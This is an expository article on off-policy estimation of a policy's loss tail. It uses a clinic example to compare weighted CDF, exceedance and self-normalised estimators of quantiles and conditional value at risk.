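# Estimating the tail of a learned policy's losses from logged data: quantiles and conditional value at risk

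## Why the average loss can hide the risk

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each case, such as which treatment to give a patient, whether to approve a loan, or which language model should answer a request. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an older policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from old records because a randomised trial would cost too much or raise ethical problems.

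Most methods for evaluating a policy from logged data estimate its average outcome. The average is not enough when a policy does almost no harm in most cases and enormous harm in a few. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) gives typical examples, including a shop that runs out of stock and loses a customer, and an insurer whose reserve does not cover a claim. For such losses, the upper tail of the distribution matters more than its centre.

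### A clinic, its log and an untried policy

A clinic treats one common condition with either tablets or an injection. For each patient, the clinic records a context, such as age, history and symptoms, before choosing an action (tablets or injection). Some months later it records a loss, the cost in dollars of treating whatever went wrong, which lies between 0 and a known maximum D, say 1000. The log holds each patient's context, action and loss, along with the probability that the logging policy, the clinic's rule at the time, chose that action for that patient. It doesn't show what would have happened under the other treatment. Researchers call this setting, with one decision per case and an outcome for the chosen action only, a contextual bandit.

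Someone now proposes a target policy that gives the injection much more often. Nobody has treated a patient under this policy, so we have to estimate from the log alone what losses it would produce and how severe the bad ones would be.

### Quantile and CVaR

Let L be the loss for a patient under the target policy. The distribution function F(t) is the probability that L is at most t, and the exceedance probability G(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that L is above t. If G(500) = 0.02, then 2% of patients cost the clinic more than 500.

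The quantile at level α, Q(α), is the smallest threshold t with F(t) ≥ α. Banks and insurers call it value at risk. Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR(α), is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so the 95% CVaR is the average over the worst 5%. Some authors use the term expected shortfall instead, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two are identical.

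Under one candidate policy, A, every patient has a mild side effect, which counts as a loss of 10. Under another, B, 99 patients in 100 have no trouble and the hundredth needs a hospital stay, which counts as a loss of 1000.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 10 | 10 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 10 | 200 |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR | 10 | 1000 |

The two policies have the same mean loss, but the quantiles misleadingly rank B as safer. Under B, 99% of patients have zero loss, so the smallest threshold that covers 95% or 99% of patients is zero. CVaR distinguishes the policies. At the 95% level, it averages the worst 5% of B's outcomes, which are the 1% with a loss of 1000 and another 4% with zero loss, giving (0.01 × 1000 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 200. At the 99% level, it averages only the patients in hospital, giving 1000.

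That calculation took a 4% slice out of the 99% of patients who lose nothing. Such slicing is necessary whenever a single value carries positive probability, which statisticians call a point mass, and the obvious shortcuts go wrong without it. The average of B's losses strictly above the 95% quantile is 1000. The average of the losses at or above it is 10, the plain mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed that CVaR lies between these two averages and gave the general definition, which splits the point mass at the quantile and takes only as much of it as the tail has room for. With λ = [F(Q(α)) − α] / (1 − α),

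CVaR(α) = λ × Q(α) + (1 − λ) × E[L | L > Q(α)].

For B at 95%, λ is 0.8 and CVaR is again 200. When no loss can exceed the quantile, CVaR equals the quantile. This is the case for A at every level and for B at any level above 99%.

An estimate built from a finite log puts all its probability on the recorded losses, so point masses are the normal case. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) give an example in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* with six equally likely losses at level 7/12. The tail has probability 5/12, which is equivalent to two and a half losses, so CVaR counts the two largest in full and the third largest at half weight.

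The mean, the quantile and CVaR can all be read from one curve, the exceedance probability G(t) plotted against t from 0 to D. The mean is the area under the curve. The quantile at level α is the length of the stretch on which G exceeds 1 − α. CVaR(α) is the area that remains after dividing the curve by 1 − α and capping it at one. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats all three as members of one family, the distorted risks, which differ only in the function they apply to G. For policy B, G is 0.01 all the way to 1000, so the mean is 10. At the 95% level, the quantile is 0 because G never exceeds 0.05, and CVaR is 200 because the curve divided by 0.05 is flat at 0.2. An estimate of the loss distribution function under the target policy therefore gives estimates of the mean, every quantile and every CVaR.

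The A and B figures are invented. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested policies from five standard safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards, allowing each episode a cost budget of 25. They ran every trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten. On one task, CPO (constrained policy optimization) had a mean cost of 19 but a worst-tenth average of 139, more than five times the budget. The CPO policy also earned little reward on that task. Of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, this was the only one in which an acceptable mean hid a bad tail. In the other eight, the mean was already over the budget, so checking it would have been enough to reject those policies.

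Papers use different conventions for signs and levels. Tetteh and Fleming write a subscript 0.1 for the worst tenth, and Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, also index CVaR by the size of the tail. In the convention above, the worst tenth is the 90% level. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, work with rewards, where low values are bad, so they average over the lower tail. Subtracting each reward from the largest possible reward converts the rewards to losses.

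### CVaR as a minimum

By its definition CVaR seems to require the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that yields both at once:

CVaR(α) = min over q of { q + E[(L − q)₊] / (1 − α) },

where (L − q)₊ stands for L − q when that is positive and for zero otherwise.

The value q can be read as a sum the clinic sets aside for each patient. The clinic always pays q, and when a loss exceeds q, it also pays a penalty of 1/(1 − α) dollars for each dollar of excess, which is $20 at the 95% level. Adding a dollar to the reserve costs $1 and saves $20 with probability G(q), the probability that the loss exceeds q. Raising the reserve is therefore worthwhile until G(q) falls to 5% or below, and the smallest q at which that happens is the 95% quantile. If the loss has no point mass there, the second term, the expected penalty,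 equals the average amount by which the worst 5% of losses exceed q, and adding q gives the average loss in the tail.

For policy B at 95%, the expression is q + 20 × 0.01 × (1000 − q) = 200 + 0.8q for any q between 0 and 1000, with a minimum of 200 at q = 0. At 99% the penalty rate is 100, the terms in q cancel, and every q from 0 to 1000 gives 1000. The quantile is the smallest of these minimizers, again 0. The 1999 proof covered only loss distributions without point masses, and the 2002 paper removed that restriction. The formula is convenient because the expression is convex in q, so a numerical search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one, and because its only unknown is an expectation, which we can estimate from a reweighted log.

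The formula also shows that computing CVaR for each kind of patient and averaging the results can understate the policy's CVaR. Suppose half the patients always cost 0 and half always cost 100. The two groups' 90% CVaRs are 0 and 100, which average to 50. But the worst tenth of all the clinic's patients cost 100 each, so the policy's 90% CVaR is 100. The average can't exceed the policy's CVaR because it minimizes over a separate q for each group, and requiring a single q for all patients cannot lower the minimum. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* applies this to learned policies, with an example in which every action the policy returns is optimal by itself, yet the policy carries extra tail risk because the data used to select the action were random.

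### What speaks for the quantile, and for CVaR

Risk theorists prefer CVaR mainly because it is coherent. A coherent risk measure never assigns a lower risk to a loss that is always larger, scales in proportion to the loss, and rises by c when every loss rises by c. It is also sub-additive, so the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Acerbi and Tasche showed that CVaR has all these properties for any loss distribution with a finite tail average. The quantile is not sub-additive. Suppose a clinic has two independent wards, each of which loses 1000 in a given week with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. Each ward has a 95% quantile of 0. The chance that at least one of them loses 1000 is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078, which is more than 0.05, so the 95% quantile of the combined loss is 1000. Each ward therefore meets a limit of zero on the quantile, but the clinic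 does not. The 95% CVaR is 800 for each ward and 1032 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 1600.

Coherence matters most to someone who adds losses up, as a bank does across its positions. It matters less to a clinic that asks about a single patient's loss. For the clinic, the better argument for CVaR is that it reflects how severe the largest losses are. If the hospital stay under policy B cost 100,000 instead of 1000, the 95% and 99% quantiles would still be 0, while the 95% CVaR would rise from 200 to 20,000.

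A quantile's insensitivity to the losses beyond it can be an advantage. Sarykalin and colleagues, drawing on their practice in risk management, note that quantile estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that ignoring the extreme tail can be wise when the data or the model describe it badly. CVaR depends on the losses about which there is least information. But Sarykalin and colleagues also warn that a quantile may entirely miss a very small chance of extremely high losses, as in some option positions.

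A quantile limit is also easy to state and to check. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, consider an operator who wants evidence that at least 99% of requests have losses within a budget τ. This means Q(0.99) ≤ τ, or equivalently G(τ) ≤ 0.01, so checking it involves a single probability at a single threshold. As they note, it limits how often losses exceed the budget but not how large those losses are. Policy B satisfies it with a budget of zero.

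### Rare disasters and short logs

So far we have assumed that the loss distribution is known. When it has to be estimated from a log, even the mean becomes unreliable, and the estimate is usually too low. Suppose that under the target policy each decision has a 1 in 1000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 1000, and otherwise has a loss of 0. The true mean is 1. Even if the logging policy had been identical to the target policy, a log of 500 decisions would contain no disaster with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%, and the estimated mean, quantiles and CVaR would then all be 0. In the remaining 39% of logs, the estimated mean is at least 2, twice the true value. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel on average over many logs, but the clinic has only one log, which more often than not will make the policy look harmless.

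The problem is worse when the target policy differs from the one that produced the log. If only 100 of the 500 logged actions match what the target policy would have done, the chance that no disaster appears among them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If one does appear, the estimated mean is 10 or more, at least ten times too high. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, the clinic needs about 3000 matching decisions, or about 15,000 records if one in five matches.

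*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when the evaluator can choose what to sample. A short pilot run can miss a rare outcome with serious consequences, and the evaluator then takes too few of the remaining samples from the part of the system that produces it. The method counters this by allocating half of the samples according to how often the policy visits each part. This remedy is not available to someone working from a finished log, who cannot collect new samples.

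### Correcting for the logging policy's choices

Matching decisions are easy to count when a policy always takes the same action. When policies choose with probabilities, the importance weight does the counting. For a record with context x and action a, it is

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x),

the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. Suppose, with new figures, that tablets cost 20 on average in later treatment and injections 60, that the logging policy gave injections to 20% of patients, and that the target policy would give them to 75%. Out of 100 logged patients, 80 had tablets and 20 had injections, for a total of 80 × 20 + 20 × 60 = 2800, or 28 a patient. The target policy's true average is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50. The weight is 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125 for a tablet record and 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75 for an injection record. Multiplying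 each loss by its weight gives (0.3125 × 1600 + 3.75 × 1200) / 100 = 50. Each injection patient stands in for 3.75 patients, because the logging policy gave the injection that much less often than the target policy would.

The general argument is one cancellation. The average of w × L under the logging policy is

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[L | x, a] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) × E[L | x, a],

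where p(x) is the probability of context x, and the right-hand side is the average loss under the target policy. Three assumptions carry the step.

The division requires overlap, meaning that the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take. Bourigault and Bourigault assume slightly more, that the weights have a known finite upper bound W. In the example W is 3.75. If the logging policy had given the injection to one patient in a hundred, W would be 75, and a single injection record would stand in for 75 patients. If the logging policy never took an action, weighting cannot recover that action's losses.

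The clinic must also know the action probabilities. Software that randomises between treatments can record them when it chooses. When doctors decide by judgement, no probability is recorded, and the analyst has to estimate it. Using 0.2 when the true probability was 0.1 halves the weight on those patients, and so halves the estimated frequency of any disaster among them.

Finally, the mix of contexts, and the distribution of the loss given the context and the action, must be the same under both policies. Taufiq explains the most common way this fails, which is unmeasured confounding. For example, the doctors might have noticed which patients looked frail and kept them off the injection without recording their frailty. The logged injection losses would then come from sturdier patients than the target policy would treat, and collecting more data in the same way would not supply the missing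 hospital stays. Randomisation with recorded probabilities prevents this, because a patient's frailty can then affect the choice only through what the clinic recorded. That is why Chandak and colleagues, who assume known probabilities, need no further adjustment for hidden confounders. Randomisation does not protect against a change in the patients themselves. If next year's patients are older than those in the log, the estimate will be wrong, because the weights correct only for the difference between the policies.

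## Estimating a new policy's loss distribution by reweighting the log

Multiplying each logged loss by its weight and averaging the products recovers the target policy's mean loss, but the products do not follow the policy's loss distribution. In the clinic's log, an injection record with a loss of 60 and a weight of 3.75 contributes 225, and a tablet record with a loss of 20 and a weight of 0.3125 contributes 6.25. No patient has a loss of 225 or 6.25, so a histogram of these products does not show how often a patient's loss would exceed 200. Chandak and colleagues point out that the usual weighted average corrects only the mean, so they apply the weights to counts of patients instead of to losses.

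### Weighting a count

Fix a threshold t, and let 1{L ≤ t} equal 1 when the loss is at most t and 0 otherwise. The distribution function F(t) is the average of this indicator under the target policy, so the cancellation that gave the mean loss works here too:

F(t) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) × P(L ≤ t | x, a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × w(x, a) × P(L ≤ t | x, a)

= E₀[w × 1{L ≤ t}].

The first line splits the patients by context and action. The second replaces π with π₀ × w, which overlap permits. The result is an average under the logging policy, written E₀, and the log is a sample from that policy. Averaging over its n records gives the weighted CDF estimate:

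F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Lᵢ ≤ t}.

Every term in the sum has expected value F(t), so the estimate is unbiased at every threshold and for every n. The records can come from more than one logging policy. If the clinic changed its rule halfway through the year, each weight uses the probability under the rule in force when that patient came in.

Chandak and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between F̂ and F over all thresholds shrinks to zero as the log grows. They choose a finite set of thresholds so that F rises very little between neighboring ones. Where F jumps, they also track its value just below the jump. The error at these thresholds goes to zero by the law of large numbers. Because F̂ and F never decrease, the error between thresholds can be only slightly larger.

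*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that no estimator can be unbiased for the whole distribution without overlap. Estimated action probabilities are a milder problem. They bias the estimate in any finite log, but Chandak and colleagues expect it to converge to the truth if the estimated probabilities do. Earlier work found that estimated weights can even reduce the error in estimating the mean from large logs, but Huang and colleagues (2021) left open whether this holds for distribution functions.

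F̂ is a step function of t that rises by wᵢ/n at each recorded loss. An injection record raises the clinic's curve twelve times as much as a tablet record does. The sum of each loss times the height of its step is the ordinary weighted mean.

### Where the estimate comes from

Two groups derived this estimate independently in 2021. Chandak and colleagues did so for policies that make a sequence of decisions; the clinic's single decision is the simplest case. Huang and colleagues (2021) derived it for contextual bandits, and report that they learned of Chandak and colleagues' work only after obtaining their main results.

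Reweighting a distribution predates both papers. Chandak and colleagues cite work on quantile treatment effects and counterfactual distributions in econometrics and causal inference. That work did not address sequential decisions or give bounds with guaranteed coverage. In simulation, Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of large portfolio losses, from which a bank calculates value at risk. *Efficient Calculation of Risk Measures by Importance Sampling* (Hult and Svensson, 2009) took up a 1996 suggestion by Glynn, reweighted the simulated tail directly, and computed quantiles and expected shortfall from it.

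The clinic's log is already finished, but the simulation researchers could choose their sampling distribution. Hult and Svensson aimed for one that put many samples in the tail and gave them small weights.

The estimate is still used. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) builds its bands for counterfactual distributions around it, assuming only that the weights are non-negative and have expected value one. The weights can be unbounded.

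### The exceedance estimate

The same derivation with 1{L > t} in place of 1{L ≤ t} gives an unbiased estimate of the exceedance probability:

Ĝ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Lᵢ > t}.

For the true distribution, F(t) and G(t) add up to one. For the estimates, every record falls on one side of t or the other, so the two sums together include each weight exactly once:

F̂(t) + Ĝ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ = w̄,

the average weight. It has expected value one but rarely equals one in a given log. There are therefore two different estimates of the tail, Ĝ(t) and 1 − F̂(t), and they differ by 1 − w̄ at every threshold.

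The gap between the two estimates can be much larger than the tail probability itself. Suppose that the clinic's log of 100 patients contains 16 injections instead of the expected 20, and that no patient cost more than 500. The average weight is (84 × 0.3125 + 16 × 3.75) / 100 = 0.8625. The exceedance estimate at 500 is 0, but 1 − F̂(500) is 0.1375, so the CDF estimate implies that about 14% of patients would cost more than 500, although none in the log did. With 24 injections, the average weight is 1.1375 and 1 − F̂(500) is −0.1375, a negative probability. Logs like these are common, since the number of injections has a standard deviation of 4 and both counts are only one standard deviation from 20.

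The identity is also useful when only summaries of the log are stored. Bourigault and Bourigault advise keeping the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares, so that the exceedance estimate and its sample variance can be computed by subtraction. A stored curve that runs to the maximum loss D already contains the sum of the weights, because F̂(D) = w̄, but a value stored at a single budget does not.

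### Why the noise differs across thresholds

Both estimates are averages of n independent terms, so each has 1/n of the variance of a single term. Squaring an indicator leaves it unchanged, which gives

n × Var F̂(t) = E₀[w² × 1{L ≤ t}] − F(t)²,

n × Var Ĝ(t) = E₀[w² × 1{L > t}] − G(t)².

Hult and Svensson prove the formula for Ĝ as a special case of one for the covariance between the estimates at two thresholds. At a high threshold t, nearly every record has a loss below t, so the CDF estimate is affected by noise in nearly all the weights, while the exceedance estimate is affected only by noise in the weights of the few records with losses above t. At a low threshold, the reverse is true.

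A small case shows how much this matters. Suppose the logging policy tosses a fair coin between two actions and the target policy always takes action 1. The weight is 2 for a record of action 1 and 0 for a record of action 2. Suppose also that 1% of the losses under action 1 exceed t. Then

n × Var F̂(t) = ½ × 4 × 0.99 − 0.99² = 0.9999,

n × Var Ĝ(t) = ½ × 4 × 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0199.

With 10,000 records, the CDF estimate has a standard error of 0.010, as large as the tail probability, while the exceedance estimate has a standard error of 0.0014. The CDF estimate would need about half a million records to match that.

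About 5,000 of the 10,000 records are of action 1, and about 50 of those have losses above t, so Ĝ(t) is about 2 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.01. Suppose the coin instead gave 5,050 records of action 1, one standard deviation more than expected, again with 50 above t. Ĝ(t) would still be 0.01, but F̂(t) would be 2 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 1, which leaves no probability above t.

Bourigault and Bourigault use a two-action example of this kind to show what the weighted indicators leave out. The term w × 1{L ≤ t} is 0 both for a record of action 2, which has no bearing on the target policy, and for a record of action 1 with a loss above t, which is the event of interest. Large losses therefore affect the CDF estimate only as a shortfall in a sum over thousands of ordinary losses.

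Huang and colleagues (2021) split the variance of the CDF estimate into three parts, which come from the randomness of the loss given the patient and the action, the mix of patients, and the logging policy's choice of action. In the coin example all patients are alike, so the mix of patients contributes nothing. The randomness of the loss adds 0.0198 to n times the variance of each estimate. The logging policy's coin flip adds 0.9801 for the CDF estimate, which is 98% of the total, but only 0.0001 for the exceedance estimate.

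The table gives the standard errors for the same example with 10,000 records and thresholds that cut off different shares of the losses.

| True exceedance probability | Standard error of the CDF estimate | Standard error of the exceedance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |

As the threshold rises, the CDF estimate's error levels off at 0.01, while the exceedance estimate's error shrinks, but more slowly than the exceedance probability. At an exceedance probability of 0.001, the standard error is 0.0004, or 45% of that probability, compared with 14% at 0.01.

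### Combining the two estimates

The exceedance estimate loses its advantage over the CDF estimate in the upper tail when the largest weights fall on the largest losses. As an extreme example, suppose that the target policy gives an experimental drug to 1% of patients, that the logging policy gave it to 0.1%, and that everyone on the drug, and nobody else, has a loss above t. Drug records then have a weight of 10 and all others a weight of about 0.99. In a log of 10,000 records, the exceedance estimate depends on about ten drug patients, give or take three, and its standard error is 0.0032. The CDF estimate depends on about 9,990 records with nearly equal weights, and its standard error is 0.0003.

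Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use the data to choose between the two estimates at each threshold. They compute the sample variance of the terms w × 1{L ≤ t} and of the terms w × 1{L > t}, and use F̂(t) if the first variance is smaller and 1 − Ĝ(t) otherwise. They prove that once the log is large enough to rank the two variances correctly, the combined estimate's error at each of a chosen set of thresholds depends on the smaller variance.

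The estimates were tested on two simulated tasks of 200 decisions each, a grid walk along the edge of a slippery cliff and a diabetes treatment simulator. On the cliff task, where the outcome is a cost, the exceedance estimate was far more accurate than the CDF estimate for the mean and for CVaR, but the CDF estimate was more accurate for the average of the best outcomes. The combined estimate was never worse than either, and with more data it was sometimes better than both. In one sentence, the paper recommends the exceedance estimate for the lower tail of rewards, which contradicts the paper's variance formulas and the cliff results.

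The rule has two weaknesses. First, the two curves differ by w̄ − 1, so the combined curve jumps by that amount wherever it switches from one to the other. If the average weight is 1.02, switching from F̂ to 1 − Ĝ makes the curve drop by 0.02, but a distribution function never decreases. The second weakness is more serious for rare disasters. If the log has no loss above t, every term of the exceedance estimate is zero, and so is its sample variance. The rule then chooses this estimate of zero because it appears to be perfectly precise.

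A choice between two estimates is also cruder than it needs to be. Simulation researchers often use control variates, which Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, explain for distribution functions. The method takes a second quantity with a known mean, observes how far its sample average missed that mean, and corrects the estimate by a multiple of the miss. In a log, the average weight can serve as the second quantity, since its mean is one:

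Ĝ(t) − β × (w̄ − 1).

Setting β = 0 gives the exceedance estimate and β = 1 gives 1 − F̂(t). The variance is smallest at

β = (E₀[w² × 1{L > t}] − G(t)) / (E₀[w²] − 1).

This is 0.01 in the coin example, so the exceedance estimate is already almost as good as possible. In the drug example it is 1.11, close to the CDF estimate. The best β is unknown in practice, and Dong and Nakayama warn that estimating it from the same data generally makes the corrected estimate biased.

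### How the error grows with the weights

Since the log is fixed, it is worth knowing how much a cleverer estimator could gain. Huang and colleagues (2022) answer this with a minimax lower bound, a limit on what any estimator can achieve in its worst case. For every estimator there is some loss distribution for which the expected value of the largest error over all thresholds is at least

c × √(E₀[w²] / n),

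where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The bound applies once n exceeds a constant times W² / E₀[w²]. The weighted CDF estimate, capped at one, achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

The proof compares two worlds that are hard to distinguish from a log. In one, every action leads to a large loss with probability ½. In the other, action a does so with a probability that differs from ½ by a small amount d(a). For n records to leave real doubt about which world produced them, the average of d(a)² under the logging policy can be at most about 1/(8n). Within that limit, the two worlds' distribution functions under the target policy differ most when d(a) is proportional to the weight of a, and the difference is then √(E₀[w²] / (8n)). An estimator that cannot distinguish the worlds must be wrong by about half this difference in one of them. In the coin example with 10,000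 records, the difference is 0.005. The log contains only about 5,000 trials of action 1, too few to distinguish reliably between a 50% and a 50.5% chance of a large loss.

The bound's hard case is a probability of one half, so the bound limits the largest error anywhere on the curve but does not directly limit the error in a 1% tail. This is why the exceedance estimate can have a standard error of 0.0014 there. The problem statement of the 2021 paper and the proof of this bound in the 2022 paper both invert the weight, putting the logging policy's probability in the numerator. The definitions of the estimators give the weight correctly.

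The quantity E₀[w²], the second moment of the weights, is 1 when the two policies agree and never exceeds the weight bound W. Huang and colleagues (2021) note that it is often far smaller than W. It has a convenient interpretation through the effective sample size,

n / E₀[w²], estimated from the log by (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of records from the target policy itself that would be as informative as the n weighted ones. When all the weights are equal, the estimate from the log is n. When one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. For the clinic, E₀[w²] is 0.8 × 0.3125² + 0.2 × 3.75² = 2.89, so 10,000 records are worth about 3,460. Had the logging policy given injections to only 1% of patients, the second moment would be 56 and the same log would be worth about 180 records. For policies that take many decisions in sequence, the weights multiply and the effective sample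 size can collapse.

Effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure how well the log covers the tail. Suppose that 1% of the clinic's patients would have a loss above t under the target policy. With 10,000 records, the exceedance estimate has a standard error of 0.0019 if all of these losses follow injections and 0.0006 if they all follow tablets. The effective sample size is 3,460 in both cases. The error for tablets is lower than the 0.0010 that the clinic would get by trying the target policy on 10,000 patients, because the old rule gave tablets far more often than the target policy would and so recorded more of these losses. Hult and Svensson sought this effect by design.

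For the tail, it is more useful to apply the same formula only to the records above the threshold, which gives (Σ w × 1{L > t})² / Σ w² × 1{L > t}. In the coin example this is about 50, the number of action 1 records above t. One over its square root is 14%, the relative error found earlier.

Both figures can mislead when the log lacks the records with the largest weights. Suppose that the logging policy gave injections to one patient in a thousand and the target policy would give them to 75%. A log of 500 patients has a 61% chance of containing no injections. Every weight in such a log is 0.25, so the effective sample size is 500, the highest value possible, even though the log has no data on three quarters of the target policy's decisions. The average weight reveals the problem, because it is 0.25 when it should be near one.

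## When the weights do not add up to one

The weighted CDF estimate ends at the average weight w̄, which is rarely exactly one. When w̄ is above one, the curve passes one before it reaches the largest recorded losses, with excess mass of w̄ − 1. When w̄ is below one, the curve ends below one, and the missing mass of 1 − w̄ is not assigned to any loss. Both errors occur at the top of the curve, which determines the upper quantiles and CVaR.

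### Two logs of ten records

In the coin example, with losses between 0 and D = 100, records of action 1 match the target policy and have weight 2, and all others have weight 0. In a log of ten records, each matching record raises the CDF estimate by 0.2, so the curve ends at one only if exactly five records match. This happens in about a quarter of such logs, and in the rest the curve ends above or below one.

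Log A has six matching records, with losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 50. The CDF estimate reaches 1.0 at a loss of 10 and 1.2 at a loss of 50. The simplest repair is to clip the curve at one, but this leaves no probability for the loss of 50. The clipped curve's 90% quantile and 90% CVaR are both 10.

Log B has four matching records, with losses 1, 2, 3 and 50. The estimated distribution function F̂ reaches only 0.8, so no threshold satisfies F̂(t) ≥ 0.9 and the estimated 90% quantile does not exist. A cautious analyst might assign the missing 0.2 of probability to the largest possible loss, D = 100. The worst tenth of the distribution then lies entirely at D, so the quantile and CVaR both become 100.

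Log A contains the same matching records as log B plus two more, with losses of 4 and 10. The largest recorded loss and its weight are the same in both logs, yet the two extra moderate losses cut the estimated CVaR from 100 to 10.

The exceedance estimate is not affected in this way, because it adds up the weights from the top. In both logs it is 0 at a loss of 50 and 0.2 just below it. Since 0.2 is more than 0.1, the 90% quantile and CVaR are 50 in both logs. The self-normalised estimate gives the same answers. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

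F̃(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Lᵢ ≤ t} / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Each matching record then has probability 1/6 in log A and 1/4 in log B, so the loss of 50 again covers the entire worst tenth.

| | 90% CVaR, log A | 90% CVaR, log B | 70% CVaR, log A | 70% CVaR, log B | Mean, log A | Mean, log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF clipped at one, missing mass at D | 10 | 100 | 8 | 83 | 4 | 31 |
| Exceedance, capped at one | 50 | 50 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 11 |
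| Self-normalised | 50 | 50 | 32 | 42 | 12 | 14 |

At the 70% level, the exceedance and self-normalised estimates no longer agree. Self-normalising lowers the estimated probability of the loss of 50 from 0.2 to 0.17 in log A and raises it to 0.25 in log B, although both logs contain the same evidence about that loss.

### Clipping at one

Clipping stops the curve from passing one but does not correct for missing mass. Huang and colleagues (2021) note that clipping lowers the variance of the CDF estimate but can introduce bias. The unclipped F̂(t) is correct on average and clipping can only lower it, so the clipped estimate is too low on average and the exceedance probability it implies is too high.

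In the coin example with 10,000 records, F̂(t) has a standard error of 0.01 at a threshold t that 1% of the target policy's losses exceed. Clipping raises the implied exceedance probability, averaged over logs, from 0.0100 to 0.0108. But in about 16% of logs, F̂(t) is at least one, so clipping makes the implied exceedance probability zero even though each of these logs contains about 50 losses above t. If the average weight is 1.01, clipping removes the worst 1% of the estimated distribution, and the 99% CVaR becomes the average of the next 1%.

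This error fades as the log grows, at the 1/√n rate given earlier.

Huang and colleagues also mention clipping each record's contribution before averaging, which may reduce the variance further and increase the bias. In the coin example, the added bias would outweigh the reduction in variance. Every weight of 2 would become 1, so the curve would end at 0.6 in log A and 0.4 in log B. It would end near one half in any long log, so more data would not correct the bias. Huang and colleagues leave open which method of turning these estimates into proper distribution functions is best.

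### Placing the missing mass at D

Placing the missing mass at D makes the curve end at one and can only raise the estimated tail. Once the missing mass reaches 1 − α, CVaR(α) equals D regardless of the losses in the log. In the coin example with 10,000 records, this happens to the 99% CVaR in about one log in six. An analyst who clips excess mass and places missing mass at D will therefore get a tail that is much too light in some logs and much too heavy in others, depending mostly on how many tosses chose action 1.

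Pessimism is justified when the mass is missing because the log lacks an important action. In the log of 500 patients that happened to contain no injections, the average weight was 0.25, so the missing mass is 0.75. Self-normalising multiplies each weight by four and returns the loss distribution of the tablets alone. The exceedance estimate counts the tablets' large losses at a quarter weight and adds nothing for injections. If injections cause the disasters, both methods understate the risk, and only the estimate that puts the missing mass at D allows for them.

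*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* separates missing mass that arises by chance from missing mass that more logging would not fix. It considers target policies that always take one particular action in each context, and identifies the records in whose context the logging policy never takes that action. Each of these records contributes a fixed value to the curve. The cautious choice places the record's whole share at the lowest reward, or at D for losses. The paper's self-normalised version then normalises the weights of the other records among themselves. If 5 of 100 patients had a context in which the logging policy never gave the target's treatment, the other 95 would supply 95% of the distribution and the remaining 5% would sit at D, making up half of the worst 10%.

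Placing those shares at the best outcome instead makes unfamiliar policies look attractive, and the paper describes this choice as risk-seeking. Neither choice would help with the log of 500 patients, because its logging policy gave injections with a probability of one in a thousand, not zero.

### The exceedance estimate at the bottom

The exceedance estimate has the same defect as the CDF estimate, but it affects the smallest losses instead of the largest. In log A, Ĝ(t) is 1.2 for every t below 1, so the implied CDF, 1 − Ĝ(t), is −0.2 there. Capping Ĝ at one removes the excess from the smallest losses, which leaves the loss of 1 with no probability. In log B, Ĝ(0) is 0.8, so the estimate assigns the missing 20% of the probability to a loss of zero, the most favourable outcome, although the log contains no zero loss.

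Weights that do not add up to one rarely matter for the upper tail. CVaR(α) depends on Ĝ only after division by 1 − α and capping at one, so a Ĝ of 0.8 near zero loss has the same effect as one of 1.2. The error affects CVaR(α) only if the average weight falls below 1 − α (0.1 at the 90% level), because the log then has too little total weight to fill the tail. At any one threshold the uncapped estimate is unbiased, and capping can lower it only where it exceeds one.

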